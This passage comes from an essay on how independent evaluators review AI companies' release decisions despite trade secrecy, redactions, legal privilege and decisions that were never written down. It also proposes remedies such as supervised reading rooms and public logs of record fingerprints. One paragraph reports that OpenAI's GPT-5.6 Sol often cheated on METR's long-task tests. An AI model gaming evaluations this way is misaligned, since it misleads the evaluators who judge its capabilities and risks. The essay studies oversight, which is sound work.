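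This is a strong argument against treating a successful audit as proof that a model is safe. It matters less for decision records, because a reviewer doesn't have to settle the scientific questions to establish who approved a release, what evidence they had and what they expected a delay to cost. The reviewer could also report that the evidence was too weak to support the decision, as METR did with Anthropic's survey.

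## Confidentiality, legal privilege and records that are never made

A reviewer may be unable to see the reasons for a decision because the company keeps the record secret, because legal privilege lets it withhold the record even from a court, or because nobody wrote the reasons down. In the invented release, the finance team's $40 million estimate is secret, but the company could show it to a reviewer who promised not to repeat it. An email asking a company lawyer whether launching at 96% would invite lawsuits is probably privileged. If the chief executive explained the real reason for launching only in a phone call, better access to the files would not reveal it.

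### What developers have good reason to keep secret

Anthropic argues that some information would help people misuse its models, and that details of its training and computing power are trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It also withholds its models' design from METR's staff, because outside evaluators may work for its competitors too. These concerns are reasonable but cover only part of a decision record. The table applies them to the invented release.

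| Part of the record | Good reason for secrecy | What the company could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that beat the safeguards | They would help attackers | The share blocked and the languages tested |
| Training method | Competitors could copy it | Whether the method makes the model harder to monitor |
| $40 million cost of delay | It hints at sales forecasts | A range, once the quarter's results are out |
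| Launch date of 1 June | Competitors could plan around it | The date and who chose it, after the launch |
| Advisory group's 4 to 1 vote | Members might face pressure over their votes | The count, without names |
| Chief executive's choice to overrule the group | Little beyond embarrassment | The choice and the reasons for it |

Much commercial information becomes less sensitive with time. For example, a competitor could use an unannounced launch date in May, but not in June, once the date is public. A company that still refuses to discuss the date a year later needs a reason other than competition.

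The hardest cases are passages that are both valuable to competitors and important for judging the risk. If a new training method makes a model more capable but harder to monitor, a company can't fully explain the danger without revealing something about the method. A person who knew about past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

### Who decides what a reviewer can publish

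In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

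METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much control a developer could have under an earlier agreement. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

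That right covered an important part of the evaluation, the conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others. METR tried to measure the longest tasks that the model could complete half the time, but the model often cheated. The result was about 11 hours of skilled human work if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI to reach its conclusion about the model's lead, so OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion. OpenAI evidently did not use its review to remove all unflattering findings, because the post included some, such as that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way.

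Anthropic now has three tiers of evaluator, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2026). Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much more access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

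SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic could refuse to let it publish the result. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

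OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". According to Apollo's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

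Apollo's rule about conversations could be a bigger obstacle to learning why OpenAI made a decision. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In the invented case, the head of safeguards might tell an assessor that the chief executive had talked only about the rival's launch. If nobody had written down the remarks and the company declined to confirm them, the assessor could report only that the company had declined and how this limited the conclusions. The rule stops one employee's mistake from becoming a published finding, but it could also keep out accurate accounts of commercial pressure, which people often discuss only in conversation.

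| Agreement | Who approves the report | What the company can remove | What the reviewer can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Legally, anything based on non-public information | METR disclosed the terms of the review |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Anthropic | No published limit | Not published |
| Anthropic's top tier (METR) | METR | Information in narrow, agreed categories | Can publicly dispute redactions |
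| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed | METR, for its overall conclusions | Any non-public information | Whether the findings depend on redacted evidence |

A company can also influence a report without redacting anything, and readers can't see those changes as they can see a redaction. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after receiving OpenAI's comments, according to Reuters. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the non-public information OpenAI redacted, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced some of their choices.

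### METR's 100-page report on Anthropic

METR's study of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much confidentiality can keep from readers. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information from METR altogether, and the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

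METR could still publish its overall conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can examine some of the evidence, such as benchmark scores, which had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but they can't examine much of the internal data that persuaded METR.

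METR discussed the problem of redacted evidence in a statement reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The public could not weigh it, so had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

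Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could be "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. The commercial and safety reasons overlap, because a technique that helps a competitor catch up also speeds up the industry. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Anthropic would have withheld a particular passage for commercial reasons alone. In Anthropic's favour, it invited the study and let METR publish a worrying conclusion two weeks before the company's stock market listing.

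METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had seen more than the private report, so redactions may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the public report could have given the wrong impression to readers who lacked the information to interpret it correctly.

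Leaving evidence out can be harder to notice than redacting it, because a summary of a staff survey, for example, looks complete to someone who has never seen the survey. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and noted that the report relied substantially on private evidence, some of which it only summarised. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

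### What legal privilege covers

In the US, legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A company can be the client, and in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court extended the protection to what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers.

Privilege does not cover the facts themselves. In the invented case, the company could probably withhold an email in which the head of safeguards asked a lawyer about the launch, but the head of safeguards would still have to say under oath how many harmful requests had got through. Copying a lawyer into an email does not make it privileged. The test report and the cost estimate would stay open to discovery because staff wrote them for business reasons.

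Privilege is harder to decide when a document mixes legal and business advice, such as a lawyer's memo on both the risk of a lawsuit and the commercial case for launching on 1 June. Federal courts in California look at the document's primary purpose, and a judge can read it privately to settle a dispute. A company that withholds privileged documents must normally identify them, often in a list of dates, authors and recipients. Even if the advice stays secret, that list can show, for example, that executives consulted lawyers the day before a launch.

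Under the same rules, OpenAI could not use privilege to hide whether GPT-4 Turbo's disputed review took place, even if Jason Kwon's advice stayed private. If OpenAI argued in its defense that it had followed Kwon's advice, it would probably have to disclose that advice, because courts do not generally let a party rely on legal advice while keeping it secret.

Overuse of privilege is hard to detect because outsiders can't read the documents to check whether they are privileged. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to reconsider its privilege claims for 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for documents withheld as privileged. The order does not establish that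 Meta had mislabelled the documents. The case is about social media addiction, so it is only indirect evidence of how Meta treats records about AI.

Privilege gives companies a reason to withhold documents even from reviewers they trust. A company that shows legal advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege, and its opponents in court can then ask for it too. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that US law lets a bank show privileged documents to its regulator without giving up the privilege against others. No similar rule appears to protect an AI company that shows privileged documents to METR.

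The EU's AI Office might be able to ask for a developer's in-house legal advice about a release. In a 2010 case about the chemical company Akzo Nobel, the EU's highest court confirmed that advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. No court appears to have decided whether the same approach applies to the AI Act.

### Decisions with no written record

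OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and after he returned, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024). In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security or the pace of development, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm reportedly never put its full findings in writing.

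The finding about safety is important because Ilya Sutskever had accused Altman of lying about safety protocols. The directors may have cared more about the alleged lying than about the protocols, in which case both accounts could be true. But the published summary does not explain what caused the loss of trust, and outsiders have no report to consult.

An oral report can be a reasonable choice, because a written one can become evidence against the company and witnesses may be more open if they don't expect their words to appear in it. OpenAI faced a real legal risk, since Musk had first sued it about a week before the summary came out. However, an oral report soon depends on what the people who heard it remember. Zico Kolter, who joined the board that August and now chairs its safety committee, would have had no full report to read. The 30,000 documents should still exist, so another investigator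 could repeat much of the work.

#### General Motors

Employees at General Motors (GM) sometimes avoided making records of safety discussions. Some GM cars had ignition switches that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, about a decade after its engineers learned that the switches could slip.

Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM's board hired to investigate, found in his 2014 report that some employees had taken no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Training material also discouraged plain language, suggesting "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Valukas struggled to establish who had made important decisions, because the matter had passed through many committees without anyone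 clearly taking responsibility.

A commercial reason did survive in GM's files. In 2005, staff closed an engineering inquiry into the switch after concluding that none of the proposed fixes was an acceptable business case. They treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers and did not yet understand that it would disable the airbags. The record therefore shows managers rejecting a repair partly because of its cost, but not knowingly accepting deaths to save money. A reader who didn't know that the engineers had classified the problem as an inconvenience could easily draw the harsher conclusion.

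#### Google's deleted chats

Google, which owns Google DeepMind, lost records that its employees had made. Many of its internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. Google left employees to decide which chats to save even when a lawsuit required it to preserve evidence. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve relevant messages in a case about its app store, and told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. In 2024, in the US government's case about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta imposed no penalty for the deletions but criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

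Both cases were about competition, and neither is evidence that Google DeepMind deleted messages about safety. They do show the limits of the law on missing records. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant documents, but it usually has no duty to create them. An executive could therefore cause serious legal trouble by deleting a message that explains a launch decision, but probably not by giving the explanation only by phone.

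### Why candid records are risky

If the model in the invented case helped someone build a weapon, the head of safeguards' written objection would be among the best evidence against the company. The company would have been legally safer, at least in the short run, if the objection had only been spoken. Staff who understand this may put less in writing, and managers may then miss the warnings they most need.

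Candid records could be expensive in litigation. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one launch in 50 leads to a lawsuit and that a candid record adds $20 million to the settlement. The record then adds an average of $400,000 per launch, eight times the $50,000 estimated earlier for drafting it. The company pays all of this, but much of the benefit of a better decision goes to people outside the company.

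But poor records can also hurt a company in court. The judge in the Boeing case counted gaps in the company's documents against its directors, and Donato let jurors do the same to Google. Companies also need records to manage risk. OpenAI's leaders restarted cybersecurity tests in July 2026 without knowing what responders had found in June, and a clearer written warning might have helped them. Nobody appears to have measured how often staff at AI companies avoid writing things down for legal reasons. Researchers could survey staff about this, since company files would not show what was left unwritten.

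### What could be done

#### Supervised reading and full reports

Supervised reading rooms work best for secret records such as the $40 million estimate, because a reviewer can check the figure without taking a copy. They help little with privileged documents and not at all with missing ones. A supervisor employed by the company could also see which launch a reviewer is investigating and warn the people involved, so the supervisor should not report to the managers under review. According to Reuters, negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work.

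A reviewer could also write two reports, a public one and a full one for directors and regulators. thezvi proposes that Congress obtain the unredacted version of METR's November report, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could check whether Anthropic's redactions were fair without revealing the company's methods to competitors. They would need enough technical knowledge to understand the evidence, and the public would have to trust both the officials and METR. A company can more easily trust its directors with secrets, but they may have approved the decision that the reviewer is criticising.

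#### Saying what is missing

Reviewers can tell readers that a report contains redactions and whether they affect its conclusions. Doing so takes little effort and reveals no secrets. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, METR employee Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist about OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

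A review of a redacted report is better if the reviewer has seen what the company removed. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions of its 2025 pilot risk report, and METR thought the redactions were justified on balance (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In a later review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions against four stated criteria, including their scope. Published criteria make it harder for a company to defend a redaction whose only purpose is to avoid embarrassment.

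#### Legal protection for safety analysis

Lawmakers could make candour less risky by limiting how opponents use safety records in court. In aviation, for example, lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in US damages suits, though they can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer's frank analysis while leaving the test results available to everyone in the case.

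US courts have been reluctant to create such protection themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The company argued that disclosure would discourage honest reviews, but the federal appeals court covering California refused to protect routine reviews made before an accident. It reasoned that companies already had good reasons to conduct them, such as avoiding injuries and lawsuits. If that is right, AI companies may need less encouragement to review safety than they suggest.

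The difficulty is deciding which documents to protect. Protecting the chief executive's reasons for launching could deprive an injured person of the best evidence that the company knowingly took the risk. But executives would still have a reason to keep their own explanations short if only the engineers' analysis were protected. Companies might also label ordinary business documents as safety analysis, much as the plaintiffs accuse Meta of overusing privilege. The most defensible compromise seems to be a narrow rule that protects dissent and technical analysis in damages suits but gives regulators access to everything. Companies would still record their commercial reasons in less detail than their safety concerns.

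#### Timestamps and compulsory records

A cryptographic timestamp adds a date to the kind of digital fingerprint described earlier, but a false memo can have a valid timestamp. A company could also timestamp two memos, one recommending a launch and one recommending a delay, and later show only the one that suited it.

An outside body could make missing or duplicate records easier to detect by keeping a numbered public log of the records' fingerprints, with one entry for each major decision. If a company launched 40 models and updates but logged only 37 records, anyone could see the gap. If it logged two records for one launch, a reviewer could ask for both. The contents would remain private, so the log would not expose trade secrets or legal advice.

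A company could keep launch decisions from going unrecorded by configuring its release system to block a launch until the decision-maker had signed a record of the options, the risk evidence, the cost of delay and any dissent. The decision-maker could still fill in the form with empty phrases, but would have to sign them before the model was released. In emergencies, such as an urgent security repair, the company could allow a day or two after the release to complete the record.
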